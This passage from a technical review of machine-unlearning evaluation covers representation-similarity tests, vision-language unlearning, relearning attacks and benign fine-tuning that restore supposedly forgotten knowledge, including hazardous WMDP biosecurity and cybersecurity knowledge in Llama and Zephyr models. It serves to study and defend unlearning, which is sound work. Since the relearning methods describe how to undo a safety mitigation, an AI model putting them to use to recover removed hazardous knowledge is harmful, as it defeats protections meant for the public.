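Dolgova and colleagues show that comparing a single pair of models can be misleading. In their vision transformers, retrained models had much higher CKA with one another than any unlearned model had with them. Their ResNet-56 models, trained without pretrained weights, were much less alike after retraining. AMUN's similarity to the chosen retrained ResNet-56 was as high as another retrained model's, or slightly higher. Anyone who compared only the ResNet-56 models would have concluded that AMUN had matched retraining.

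Comparing sets of 20 models helps distinguish the effects of unlearning from chance differences between models. A feature that only one retrained model learned may well have a match in a second group of 20 retrained models. If retraining repeatedly produces a feature that none of 20 unlearned models has, its absence is hard to attribute to chance. Dolgova and colleagues set the matching threshold γ so that two independent groups of retrained models had a small discrepancy, and the link with accuracy on flowers persisted when they varied γ. Like certified unlearning, this test compares collections of models, but it gives no guarantee.

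Because of this tolerance, the measure can miss real failures. It uses the best match among 1,500 candidates (20 models with 75 patterns each), so a feature counts as recovered even if only one unlearned model has it. A feature that is present but much too weak also gets little or no penalty. In a separate check of feature strengths, several methods differed substantially from the original model even on features that matched. The discrepancy is therefore more reliable when it shows a difference than when it shows none.

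### Vision-language models

Training a set of retrained models is practical only when each takes little compute. Yong and colleagues trained their ten models in just under one hour on a single graphics processor. For a large model, experimenters can repeat only the last stage of training, as in TOFU, and usually only a few times.

Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, evaluated unlearning in models that answer questions about images. They fine-tuned each model on multiple-choice questions by training a small set of added weights, then repeated the fine-tuning without the forget set to make the retrained version. They call this version a useful reference but not a gold standard, because the retain set may contain related information and another training recipe would give a different model.

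Of the 234 unlearned models, 170 still answered at least 70% of the retained questions correctly. In 132 of these 170, accuracy on the forget and retain sets was closer to the retrained model's than the original model's had been. But in 159 of the 170, the internal activations on forgotten questions had moved further from the retrained model's. Most of the 170 therefore became more like the retrained model in accuracy but less like it in activations. As with distances between weights, though, a larger distance between activations is weak evidence that information remained.

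Khan and colleagues also trained the models with the answer options in shuffled orders and reshuffled them for the test. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, the unlearned models answered 25% of the forgotten questions correctly and the retrained model answered 6%. The researchers take this as a sign that forgotten answers were still recoverable. But ScienceQA questions have at most five options, so guessing would score at least 20%. The retrained model must have been consistently wrong, and an unlearned model that had merely become less certain could have scored 25% without remembering any answers.

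## Relearning attacks on language models

Anyone who can download an unlearned language model's weights can briefly fine-tune it on some or all of the forgotten material. For knowledge from pretraining, researchers rarely have a retrained model to attack for comparison, so they need another way to distinguish knowledge that remained in the weights from knowledge the model learned during the attack.

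### Training on some facts and testing on others

Suppose a model has unlearned the birth years of 100 people. If an attacker fine-tunes it on all 100 and then tests it on them, a high score is little evidence that the model retained the birth years, because a model that had never seen these names would learn the answers too. If the attacker trains on 80 and tests on the other 20, the training doesn't reveal the answers, since one person's birth year doesn't reveal another's. Apart from lucky guesses, correct answers about the 20 must come from information that remained in the weights after unlearning.

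Deeb and Roger (2024) built a test on this principle in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They trained models on some of the supposedly unlearned facts, such as the dates of historical events, and then tested them on other unlearned facts that could not be guessed from the first group. For facts learned in pretraining, this attack recovered 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning, which shows that the methods they tested had mostly hidden the facts rather than removed them.

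A percentage like this includes lucky guesses. For example, a model might score 80% on four-option questions before unlearning and 25%, the score expected from guessing, afterwards. If relearning restores it to 88% of its earlier accuracy, it scores 70.4%. It has then regained 45.4 of the 55 points it lost, or 83%.

Deeb and Roger also tested unlearning on invented birthdays that they had taught the model by fine-tuning. Their results suggest that tests on recently taught facts can make unlearning look more robust than it is for facts from pretraining. TOFU and MUSE use recently taught material, so good results on them may not hold for facts from pretraining.

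The method works best for isolated facts. Chapters of a virology textbook overlap, so a model trained on some of them can work out part of the rest. A failed attack is also weaker evidence than a successful one, since another learning rate or a longer run might have worked.

### Recovery in Yi-6B and Qwen-2.5-7B

Xu and colleagues tested relearning across many methods and settings, but they mostly scored models on the same text used in the attack. They trained Yi-6B, a language model with 6 billion weights, to unlearn arXiv abstracts and GitHub code, and Qwen-2.5-7B to unlearn mathematics problems. The six main methods were gradient ascent, two versions of it that protect the retain set, NPO with and without such protection, and random labelling. In the standard attack, the relearning data was as large as the forget set, and the attacker had no access to the pretraining data.

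In the simplest experiment, Yi-6B received one deletion request and then one pass of fine-tuning over the whole forget set. The original model's accuracy on that set was 78.9%. After unlearning, accuracy was still 74–78% with random labelling and 66–71% with one of the protected versions of gradient ascent. Relearning therefore had little to recover, and accuracy afterwards was about 77% with both methods.

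A stronger test used a long series of deletion requests. Gradient ascent and random labelling went through 100 requests. The table shows forget-set accuracy before and after relearning, for two learning rates. UnDIAL trains the model on an adjusted version of its own predictions, AltPO adds alternative answers to NPO's negative feedback, and PDU treats unlearning as constrained optimisation.

| Method | Learning rate 0.000005 | Learning rate 0.00003 |
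|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 9.1% → 80.0% | 0.0% → 2.1% |
| Random labelling | 0.1% → 80.8% | 0.0% → 4.3% |
| RMU | 22.1% → 78.5% | 2.3% → 45.5% |
| UnDIAL | 27.4% → 79.1% | 7.9% → 61.3% |
| AltPO | 19.8% → 75.9% | 4.8% → 52.4% |
| PDU | 14.7% → 72.1% | 1.6% → 41.2% |

At the lower rate, relearning undid nearly all the forgetting for every method. At the higher rate, models unlearned with gradient ascent or random labelling barely recovered, but they had also lost all their accuracy on the retain set, and it stayed below 3% after the attack. The four newer methods did better. Their retain-set accuracy after relearning was 55–60%, compared with 65.5% originally, while a larger part of the forget-set loss remained.

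The mathematics experiment is closer to a test on held-out material, because the forgotten problems used for relearning came from a different collection than the test problems. After six unlearning requests with gradient ascent at a learning rate of 0.000003, Qwen-2.5-7B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 80.1% to zero. Relearning raised it to 83.2%. Such a brief attack is unlikely to have taught school mathematics from nothing, so most of the ability had probably survived. But after 100 requests at a learning rate of 0.000005, the score stayed at zero after relearning, although Yi-6B had recovered fully at that setting.

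### Four regimes of forgetting

Xu and colleagues classify these outcomes by whether the model also lost knowledge it should have kept and whether relearning restores forget-set accuracy. They call widespread loss catastrophic. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | Retained knowledge largely intact | Retained knowledge also lost |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy returns** | Reversible, non-catastrophic: Yi-6B after one request | Reversible, catastrophic: gradient ascent, 100 requests at the lower rate |
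| **Accuracy does not return** | Irreversible, non-catastrophic: the ideal | Irreversible, catastrophic: gradient ascent, 100 requests at the higher rate |

No fixed thresholds separate the regimes. In the main experiments, no model reached the ideal regime, and relearning on a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance.

They came closest by combining gradient difference with WAGLE, which updates only the weights most important for forgetting. Forget-set accuracy fell to 37.8%, and fine-tuning on retain-set text raised it only to 46.9%. But this attacker had no forget-set text, the most effective relearning data elsewhere. Retain-set accuracy had also dropped by almost ten points, so "non-catastrophic" somewhat understates the damage.

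### What a comparison with the original model leaves open

Measuring recovery against the original model is useful to a developer who wants to prevent an ability from being recovered, but it is a poor test of deletion. If a retrained model learned the forget set quickly and ended up near the original's accuracy, it could count as reversible too. A model that still scores 2.1% after training on the forget set is unlike a retrained one.

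The forget set makes this problem worse because a model that had never seen these abstracts and programs would have seen many others, and could probably predict much of the text. If that retrained model's accuracy were 70%, an unlearned model at 58% would have forgotten too much, and most of its later rise to 77% would only bring it level with the retrained model. Xu and colleagues did not train such a model, so its actual accuracy is unknown.

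Some of the recovery is certainly new learning. After 100 requests at the lower rate, NPO with a penalty for changing retain-set outputs had lowered forget-set accuracy only from 78.9% to 77.6%. Relearning then raised it to 83.8%, above the original. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning followed by relearning can improve a model's features. A simpler explanation is that the attack trained the model on the text used to score it. Fine-tuning the original model in the same way would show how much of the gain occurs without unlearning.

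Another part of the recovery may come from repairing general damage to the model. In one experiment, processing 100 unlearning requests with gradient ascent reduced Yi-6B's accuracy on the forget set to zero. The table shows its accuracy after relearning on different amounts of text, each given as a share of the forget set's size.

| Amount of text | From the forget set | From the retain set |
|---|---|---|
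| 10% | 67.3% | 0.05% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% |

When the full amount was used, retain-set text raised accuracy almost as much as the forgotten text did, and unrelated text also helped, though less. A model that scores zero has lost the ability to write English or code, and any ordinary text may help restore that ability. This would raise accuracy on abstracts whether or not the model still remembers the ones it was supposed to forget.

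The 10% row is better evidence of surviving knowledge. Even if the model got everything right in the tenth it was trained on, it must have scored about (67.3 − 10)/0.9 = 63.6% on the rest. Training on the same amount of retain-set text had almost no effect. But forget-set text also trains the model on the right kind of writing, and we could only tell how much of the 63.6% is memory by comparing with a retrained model or using isolated facts.

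### What the internal measurements add

Accuracy after unlearning does not predict whether a model will recover. In the first table, gradient ascent left Yi-6B at 9.1% in one case and 0.0% in the other, and only the first model recovered. Xu and colleagues therefore looked inside the models with four measurements:

- **PCA similarity.** This is the cosine between a layer's main direction of variation before and after unlearning, according to principal component analysis (PCA).
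- **PCA shift.** This is how far a layer's average activation has moved, measured along the original model's two main directions. Averaging the distance over all layers gives the mean PCA distance.
- **CKA.** This compares each layer's features before and after unlearning.
- **Fisher information.** This is the average squared gradient for each weight, which shows how sensitive the model's predictions are to that weight.

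After a single request, all four barely changed. After 100 requests, the activations moved further, and at the higher learning rate they did not return. Fisher information also fell, meaning that the loss had become less sensitive to the weights. With gradient ascent on Yi-6B, the mean PCA distance before the attack separated the two outcomes clearly:

| Learning rate | PCA distance before relearning | PCA distance after relearning | Forget-set accuracy after relearning |
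|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 9.6 | 2.1 | 80.8% |
| 0.000005 | 11.5 | 1.4 | 80.0% |
| 0.00003 | 133.2 | 104.6 | 2.1% |

This supports their explanation that a small change near the output can ruin a model's answers while leaving its earlier layers intact, so relearning has little to repair.

The distance is less useful for comparing methods. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a gradient-ascent model at a distance of 2.56 recovered from 0.0% to 77.2%, while an NPO model at 1.26 recovered from 20.6% to 43.6%. The model that had moved further was easier to restore. The scale also differs greatly between models, so a threshold found on Yi-6B would be useless for Llama.

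All four measurements compare the unlearned model with the original. A CKA near 1 shows that the two process text similarly, but a retrained model might score just as high, since leaving out a small set of abstracts might not change how a model represents language. High similarity is therefore evidence that recovery will be easy, but not that the model still contains the forgotten text.

### Resistance caused by collapse

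Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, use Fisher information to identify models that resist relearning only because they no longer work. They measure the relative change in Fisher information on three kinds of text: the forget set, related text that the model should retain, and general text from Wikipedia. A large change on general text suggests that unlearning has damaged the whole model.

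One study used WMDP to unlearn hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Llama-3.1-8B, then gave 11 unlearned models the same relearning budget. The accuracy column shows the average gain on the biology and cybersecurity questions.

| Condition of the model | Methods | Fisher change on general text | Accuracy regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost unchanged | ATU, RSV, Obliviate | under 1% | −0.2 to 0.6 points |
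| Changed but still working | RMU, Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 0.2–2.2% | 5.9 to 30.2 points |
| Collapsed | Gradient ascent, gradient difference, LoKU+FILA | 11.4–15.3% | 0.0 to 1.2 points |

The methods in the first group had hardly unlearned anything, so an attack had almost no accuracy to regain. Those in the last group had damaged the models' general ability so much that a short attack couldn't repair it. The two groups therefore look equally robust when judged by the accuracy regained.

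RMU regained 27.4 points of accuracy and its variant Adaptive-RMU regained 30.2, close to everything each method had removed. The amounts removed can be estimated from gradient ascent, which cut accuracy by 55.1% of its starting value and left it at chance. If chance is 25%, the original model scored about 55.7%, so RMU's relative cut of 48.4% was about 27 points and Adaptive-RMU's 53.9% was about 30.

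Across the 11 models, those with a larger Fisher change on the forget set tended to regain more accuracy (rank correlation 0.65). This seems to conflict with the finding in Yi-6B that large internal changes prevent recovery. But models that lost more accuracy had more to regain, and three of the 11 had lost almost none. Dividing the accuracy regained by the accuracy lost would remove this effect.

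Ataee and Triantafillou did not attack a retrained model, so their test can't show how much of the 27 points a model without the knowledge would also gain. It does show that relearning results need to be paired with a check on general ability. They also found that a method's effect can vary between models, as RMU clearly changed Llama-3.1-8B but barely changed Qwen3-32B.

### Spectral updates beside a retrained model

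The missing comparison is practical on TOFU because its retrained model takes little compute to train. *Spectral Unlearning* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used it to test a change to the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. The usual optimiser, AdamW, rescales the update for each weight separately, while spectral unlearning treats each matrix of weights as a unit.

The gradient G for a matrix can be split into independent directions, each with a strength:

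G = UΣVᵀ

U and V hold the directions, and Σ holds the strengths. The spectral update drops the strengths and changes the weights by −ηUVᵀ, where η is the learning rate. If two directions have strengths 10 and 0.1, plain gradient descent moves the weights 100 times as far along the first as along the second, while the spectral update moves them equally far along both. Choi and colleagues approximate the spectral update with existing optimisers because computing the split exactly at every step would take too long.

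This may help because unlearning no longer concentrates on a few strong gradient directions. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* makes a similar argument about directions in a model's internal representations, so these results don't directly test that argument.

For the relearning test, they had models unlearn 10% of TOFU (400 questions), then fine-tuned each model on 40 of those questions, chosen at random. They measured extraction strength, which is high when the model can complete an answer word for word from only its start. If the first 3 words of a 20-word answer are enough, the strength is 1 − 3/20 = 0.85.

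The retrained model's extraction strength stayed low throughout the attack. A random 40 questions will usually include some about the same authors as the other 360, so a model could learn useful details from them, but this control shows that such learning contributed little. NPO with spectral updates stayed close to the retrained model throughout. For gradient difference and RMU, extraction strength ended lower with spectral updates than with AdamW. RMU with AdamW rebounded sharply.

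This is one of the better results for an approximate method on a language model. Its main weakness is that it covers only TOFU's recently taught facts. On WMDP, Choi and colleagues measured forgetting but not relearning. Spectral NPO reduced Zephyr's accuracy on the biosecurity questions from 63.9% to 40.9%, compared with 51.2% for ordinary NPO. The model still answered many questions correctly before any attack.

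### Rewarding answers that cannot be traced to the forget set

In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) introduce a method called DareU. They first train a small classifier to predict which data owner's material a response came from. They then use reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward outputs more likely, to steer the model away from responses that the classifier attributes to the forget set. A second term in the training objective keeps the model's predictions on retained material close to those of the original model.

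Unlike gradient ascent, this method does not specially reward gibberish. A plausible wrong answer, which is what a retrained model tends to produce, can score well. The table compares word overlap between Llama-2-7B's output and the correct text, where 1 is a complete match. The best result is the one closest to the retrained model's.

| Model | TOFU, forget set | TOFU, retain set | arXiv, forget set | arXiv, retain set |
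|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.908 | 0.901 | 0.825 | 0.895 |
| Retrained | 0.381 | 0.917 | 0.172 | 0.908 |
| DareU | 0.407 | 0.797 | 0.456 | 0.704 |
| NPO | 0.286 | 0.318 | 0.522 | 0.642 |
| Gradient difference | 0.419 | 0.601 | 0.243 | 0.442 |

DareU had the best balance among the approximate methods, but it fell short of retraining. On TOFU, it nearly matched the retrained model on the forget set but lost some retained knowledge. On arXiv abstracts, it left much more of the forget-set text in the model.

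Lu and colleagues also report that DareU prevents rapid recovery when an attacker fine-tunes on the forget set. As with relearning delay, the standard for comparison is how fast the retrained model learns that set. There is reason for caution because DareU's reward depends only on the model's output, and Lee and colleagues showed in distillation experiments that matching outputs doesn't prevent fast relearning.

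### High benchmark scores without resistance

*BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) reports a method that does well on ordinary tests but fails the relearning test. The method makes the model's next-word predictions on the forget set more uncertain, until they reach 70% of the maximum uncertainty. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that is as uncertain as an even choice among 32,000^0.7, or about 1,400, tokens. Between these steps, the method trains the model on the retain set to repair any damage.

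BLADE's combined score on TOFU was 0.803 when Llama-3.2-1B had to forget 10% of the data. The method also resisted attackers well when they could only send prompts, but its performance degraded when an attacker fine-tuned the unlearned model on the original forget data. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues think BLADE changes the model only enough to remove traces of the forgotten text from its predictions, which leaves no safety margin against an attack.

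BLADE freezes the original weights and trains only small added matrices, called LoRA adapters, which make up about 0.2% of the parameters in a 7-billion-weight model. Switching the adapters off restores the original model. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues present this as a convenience for developers, but if a developer released the adapters separately, an attacker could remove them without fine-tuning. Merging the adapters into the weights would prevent this, though the change to the weights would still be small.

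The benchmark score is also a poor measure of how closely a model matches a retrained one. The retrained model scored only 0.677 because its answers shared some words with the correct ones, as fluent guesses usually do. Its word overlap on the forget set was 0.379, compared with 0.039 for BLADE. A perfect copy of the retrained model would therefore have ranked below BLADE, PDU and RMU.

### How the attack's settings change the verdict

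**Learning rate.** A model can look robust if the attack's learning rate is too low, as Rosati and colleagues found with sharpness-aware unlearning, or so high that the attack damages the model. Xu and colleagues label each relearning run with the learning rate of the preceding unlearning run. In their runs labeled 0.00003, forget-set accuracy was 77.0% after six unlearning requests with gradient difference. Relearning on the forget set lowered it to 61.6% and the GSM8K score from 37.8% to 7.3%.

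Training on a text should not make a model worse at predicting it, so the attack probably damaged the model at this learning rate. This casts doubt on some of the cases Xu and colleagues classify as irreversible, since a gentler attack on the same weights might have succeeded. It also affects one of their examples of easily reversed forgetting, NPO after six requests at 0.00003, where forget-set accuracy was 71.6% before relearning and 71.2% after. Trying a range of learning rates, as Lee and colleagues did, avoids the problem.

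**Amount of data and number of steps.** When the collapsed Yi-6B was attacked with retain-set text, it showed no recovery at 10% of the budget but almost complete recovery at the full budget. Repeating a small dataset can strengthen an attack as much as enlarging it. In Fan and colleagues' attacks on models unlearned with NPO, three passes over 20 samples restored as much accuracy as one pass over 60. Longer attacks are harder to interpret when the model is tested on the same text it was trained on, because it learns more of that text with every pass. If the test uses held-out facts, the researcher can run the attack until accuracy stops rising.

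Relearning can raise a model's membership inference score without restoring its ability to predict the forgotten data. After 100 requests at the higher rate, gradient ascent left Yi-6B with 0.0% accuracy on the forget set, and relearning raised it only to 2.1%. Yet the same model's membership inference score rose from 26.1 to 74.5, above the original model's 70.8. This score depends only on whether the model gives higher probabilities to forget-set text than to retain-set text. It rose because the probabilities recovered faster on the forget set than on the retain set, although the model could no longer predict either.

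Accuracy can also mislead. After NPO at a learning rate of 0.000005, Qwen-2.5-7B's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 9.0% to 24.1%, even though the model was supposed to forget mathematics. Its GSM8K score fell from 80.1% to 71.8%. Unlearning is unlikely to have taught the model harder mathematics, so the gain on MATH may come from how it laid out its answers. If so, a later change in its MATH score would be weak evidence of what it had relearned.

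## Recovery during ordinary downstream fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can restore knowledge that a language model has unlearned, even when the user isn't mounting a relearning attack. Most people who fine-tune a model have other goals, such as better mathematics or a classifier for film reviews, and they may not know that it has been through unlearning. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models could screen their data for a forbidden topic, but screening won't prevent this recovery if unrelated data also causes it.

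### Benign relearning

Hu, Fu and colleagues studied this effect, benign relearning, in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024). *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes one of their experiments, in which a model unlearned a passage from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix* and was then fine-tuned on character descriptions written by a GPT model. The descriptions gave only general facts, such as Harry's date of birth, yet the model reproduced the unlearned passage. Nobody could reconstruct a novel's wording from such descriptions, so the weights must still have held the passage.

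Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, BLUR, to test how closely the fine-tuning text has to be related to the forgotten material. It covers Harry Potter trivia, WMDP's hazardous knowledge and facts about 200 famous people. Each topic has three tiers of fine-tuning text. For Harry Potter, these are passages about Harry, passages about wizards and magic in general, and Lorem Ipsum, a meaningless Latin filler text. The table shows word overlap with the original model's answers, from 0 to 1.

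| Forgotten material | Method | Unlearned | High relevance | Medium relevance | Lorem Ipsum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | Gradient ascent | 0.291 | 0.491 | 0.348 | 0.292 |
| Harry Potter | NPO | 0.280 | 0.492 | 0.334 | 0.286 |
| Harry Potter | SCRUB | 0.183 | 0.422 | 0.370 | 0.300 |
| WMDP | Gradient ascent | 0.122 | 0.310 | 0.167 | 0.155 |
| WMDP | NPO | 0.080 | 0.261 | 0.169 | 0.146 |
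| WMDP | SCRUB | 0.212 | 0.283 | 0.261 | 0.242 |
| Famous people | Gradient ascent | 0.183 | 0.286 | 0.275 | 0.158 |
| Famous people | NPO | 0.109 | 0.247 | 0.259 | 0.096 |
| Famous people | SCRUB | 0.301 | 0.326 | 0.309 | 0.255 |

The most relevant text did best in eight of the nine rows, and Hu and colleagues conclude that relevance affects recovery. Relearning on Lorem Ipsum lowered the score in all three rows about famous people, although they write that relearning raised it in every case.

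Some of the gains may not be recovered knowledge. Hu and colleagues meant to leave out all the answers, but the high-relevance Harry Potter text gives his birth date, and one test question asks for his birthday. In the WMDP rows, fine-tuning may partly have repaired damaged language. Hu and colleagues measured the answers' perplexity, which is high when the original model assigns a text low probability. It was 229 after gradient ascent, compared with 1.5 for the original model's own answers. SCRUB, whose answers had a perplexity of only 3.3, gained least from the high-relevance text.

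The tiers also differ in size, and each model trained for one pass, so a larger tier meant more weight updates. When Yoon and colleagues gave every tier the same number of steps and took the best score at any step, most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared. For Harry Potter, Lorem Ipsum then worked about as well as passages about Harry.

### Sentence form and topic

Yoon and colleagues argue that the form of the sentences matters more than their topic. They started with a Llama-2-7B model fine-tuned on all of TOFU's invented authors and made it unlearn ten of them, using gradient ascent, NPO or SCRUB. The test questions ask for the forgotten authors' full names. One, for example, asks for the name of the author born in Kuwait City on a certain date, who is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. They then fine-tuned the unlearned models on one of two sets:

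- **Same topic.** These are the other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born.
- **Same form.** These ask for the full names of authors in the retain set, such as one born in Taipei.

To measure similarity of form, they count the fewest single-character changes d that turn one text into the other. If L is the length of the longer text, the similarity is

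s = 1 − d/L

The phrases "born in Kuwait" and "born in Taipei" are 14 characters long and differ in six, so their similarity is 1 − 6/14 ≈ 0.57. The average similarity to the test questions was 0.45 for the same-form set and 0.23 for the same-topic set.

The next table shows, for one group of runs, how often a model gave the forgotten name in full. The retrained model is a Llama-2-7B fine-tuned without the ten authors.

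| Fine-tuning steps | Retrained, either set | Unlearned, same topic | Unlearned, same form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| 23 | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| 35 | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| 47 | 0% | 0% | 70% |

Neither set taught the retrained model a single name, so the unlearned model must have kept the names it recovered. The same-topic set's failure is striking because that set repeats the forgotten names many times and even pairs Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti with Kuwait City. Same-form questions also restored more names with all three unlearning methods. SCRUB suppressed the names soonest, but the same-form set brought all of them back. The test is small, though, and the rates are all multiples of 10%, as they would be with one question per author.

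The likely reason is that most of the answers open with nearly the same words, such as "The full name of the author is". Unlearning raised the loss on these shared words more than on the names. When Yoon and colleagues supplied the opening words, a model unlearned with gradient ascent completed them with the right name about 90% of the time. Fine-tuning on other full-name questions restores the opening words, and the model then gives the name.

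Their evidence is weaker for knowledge from pretraining, where they had no retrained model for comparison. After unlearning ten Harry Potter questions, they fine-tuned the model on similar questions about other fictional worlds, such as Frodo's birthday. GPT-4o's ratings of its Harry Potter answers rose to the original model's level and sometimes above it. The ratings above that level suggest that the fine-tuning also taught the model how to answer trivia questions in general. Fine-tuning on passages about Harry had little effect, even though the passages answered five of the ten questions in whole or in part.

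In a WMDP experiment, researchers took sentences from a forgotten biochemistry passage and replaced the key words with nonsense, so that "enzymes" became "caravans". Training on this text restored nearly all the forgotten answers within about 24 steps. But the text still named ACE, the enzyme the passage is about, so it shared the passage's topic as well as its form.

Sentence form doesn't obviously explain BLUR's results either. The similarity scores in BLUR are all between 0.177 and 0.225, and Lorem Ipsum can hardly have the same sentence forms as English trivia.

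Their remedy, syntactic diversification, uses GPT-4o to rewrite the forget-set questions in many forms before unlearning, while the answers, at least in their examples, keep the original wording. With gradient ascent, the names did not return once unlearning had run for 50 steps, and supplying the opening words no longer revealed them. Unlearning also needed fewer steps and so did less damage, with a combined score on the retain set rising from 0.16 to 0.31. However, the relearning questions in this test had the original form, which the rewritten forget set no longer shared.

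### Conflicting results on unrelated data

In *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) unlearned WMDP's hazardous knowledge in Zephyr with RMU or NPO, then fine-tuned the model on one of six ordinary tasks until its accuracy levelled off. The tasks were school mathematics (GSM8K), news topics, the sentiment of film reviews, pronoun puzzles (WinoGrande), logical relations between sentences, and spotting paraphrased questions. On average, the RMU model's accuracy on the biosecurity questions rose from 32% to 58%, close to the original model's 63% after the same fine-tuning.

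Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested two relatives of RMU in *Beyond forgetting*. RAd adds a chosen direction to the model's activations on forget-set text, and RAb removes one. Fine-tuning on up to 1,000 unrelated passages from Wikitext did not restore the knowledge, but small amounts of forget-set text or related papers did. When RAd used a random direction, fine-tuning on five forget-set samples raised biosecurity accuracy from 26.8% to 59.0%.

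In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) made Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct unlearn the answers to 100 questions about five historical topics, including the Salem witch trials and the eruption of Krakatoa. They counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed every paraphrase of the question, both with and without other questions and answers placed before it.

| Source | Method | Unrelated fine-tuning data | Accuracy on forgotten questions |
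|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | RMU | Six tasks | 32% → 58% |
| Wang and colleagues | NPO | Six tasks | 48% → 53% |
| Dang and colleagues | RAd, RAb | Wikitext | No recovery |
| Singh and colleagues | RMU | Text on other subjects | 12% → 14% |
| Singh and colleagues | Gradient difference | Text on other subjects | 2% → 51% |

Wang and Dang disagree, and neither the metric nor the amount of training easily explains why. Both tested Zephyr on WMDP's multiple-choice questions. Dang and colleagues trained on one passage at a time for three passes over the data, so their largest run had 3,000 weight updates.

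The fine-tuning data may explain more. Wikitext was also the retain set during Dang and colleagues' unlearning, which kept the model's activations on such text close to the original model's. Further training on it may therefore change little, whereas the six tasks were new to the unlearned models. This doesn't hold in general, because fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid NPO in Cheng and Amiri's experiments, and fine-tuning image classifiers on retain-set photographs restored their performance on forgotten ones. The unlearning method probably matters too. Fine-tuning RMU, RAd and RAb models on both Wikitext and the six tasks would separate the effect of the data from that of the method.

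RMU's results may differ between Wang's and Singh's studies partly because the questions differ. A model needs only a slight preference for the right option to answer a multiple-choice question, while Singh and colleagues' questions require it to produce a date, name or place. Their RMU model also learned its forget set as short questions and answers, not as scientific papers.

### Old knowledge or new learning

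Unlearned text can return even when the fine-tuning data doesn't contain it. Wang and colleagues used NPO to unlearn the BBC articles in MUSE, which reduced the model's score for word-for-word recall from 58.4 to 2.5. Fine-tuning on WinoGrande's pronoun puzzles raised the score to 57.3. These puzzles can't teach a model the text of BBC articles, and MUSE's retrained model scores only 20.8 on the same test, so most of the recovered text must have remained in the weights after unlearning.

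The WMDP result is harder to interpret because there is no retrained model for comparison. The six tasks didn't teach biosecurity, since the original model's accuracy barely changed after the same fine-tuning. But if a retrained model would have scored 50% from general biology alone, a rise from 32% to 58% would mostly reflect the return of knowledge that unlearning should not have removed.

New learning and inference are even more plausible explanations for recovery when the fine-tuning text is related to the forgotten topic. Of these downstream fine-tuning studies, only Yoon and colleagues' TOFU experiment has a retrained control to rule out these explanations.

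### Invariant unlearning

Wang and colleagues' defence, invariant LLM unlearning (ILU), adds a penalty to an existing unlearning loss. It adapts invariant risk minimisation, a technique for training one model whose final predictor is optimal in several different settings. Here each downstream task counts as a setting. Let U be the loss of RMU or NPO, D a fine-tuning dataset, f the model's output and L the loss on D. ILU minimises

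U + λ [ dL(D; w·f)/dw at w = 1 ]²

The number w multiplies the model's output and is fixed at 1. The penalty is large if slightly rescaling the output would change the loss on D, and zero if the loss is flat at w = 1.

For example, suppose the model outputs 2, the right answer is 3, and the loss is half the squared error. Multiplying the output by w gives a loss of ½(2w − 3)², whose derivative at w = 1 is −2, so the penalty is 4λ. The penalty is zero if the model outputs 3, and also if it outputs 0, because rescaling 0 has no effect. The penalty therefore restrains only how sensitive the loss is to rescaling the output, and it does not stop the model from learning the task.

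Wang and colleagues used only GSM8K as D. With ILU, fine-tuning on the six tasks raised the RMU model's biosecurity accuracy only from 32% to an average of 35%. After fine-tuning on each of the five tasks that ILU had not trained on, its biosecurity accuracy was between 33% and 38%. The NPO model's biosecurity accuracy stayed at 44%. The models learned the new tasks about as well as they did without ILU. Training ILU on three datasets did not improve the protection.

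They explain this by comparing directions in weight space. After plain NPO, the change in weights from fine-tuning had a cosine similarity of −0.41 with the change from unlearning, so fine-tuning partly reversed it. With ILU the similarity was 0.09, so the two changes were nearly perpendicular. This shows that fine-tuning interfered less with unlearning under ILU, but it doesn't explain why a penalty on the output's scale should have that effect.

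ILU also helped against deliberate relearning on 60 forget-set samples, though less. RMU's accuracy rose to 64% without ILU and 46% with it. In the same comparison, accuracy for RMU with SAM rose only from 34% to 40%, but Fan and colleagues reported a rise from 34% to 60% for an attack of the same size. Wang and colleagues report one minus accuracy, so a 60% accuracy entered without conversion would read as 40% accuracy, which would explain the difference. If so, ILU would have protected RMU better than SAM did.

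On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, NPO with ILU resisted recovery as well as TAR did when fine-tuned on the six tasks, and it took about 2 hours to train, compared with 124 for TAR. On the BBC articles, ILU kept word-for-word recall at zero, well below the retrained model's score.

### A possible mechanism

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, by Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), offers a theory of why later fine-tuning reverses earlier training. Let P be the probability that a model gives a desired kind of answer, such as a safe one. For a small training step, they show that the change in P is proportional to

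P(1 − P) × (rebound + driving force)

The driving force depends on the new training data, and the rebound on what the model already does. In the simplest case, where training on one token doesn't affect any other,

rebound = −P Σ aᵢ² + (1 − P) Σ bᵢ²

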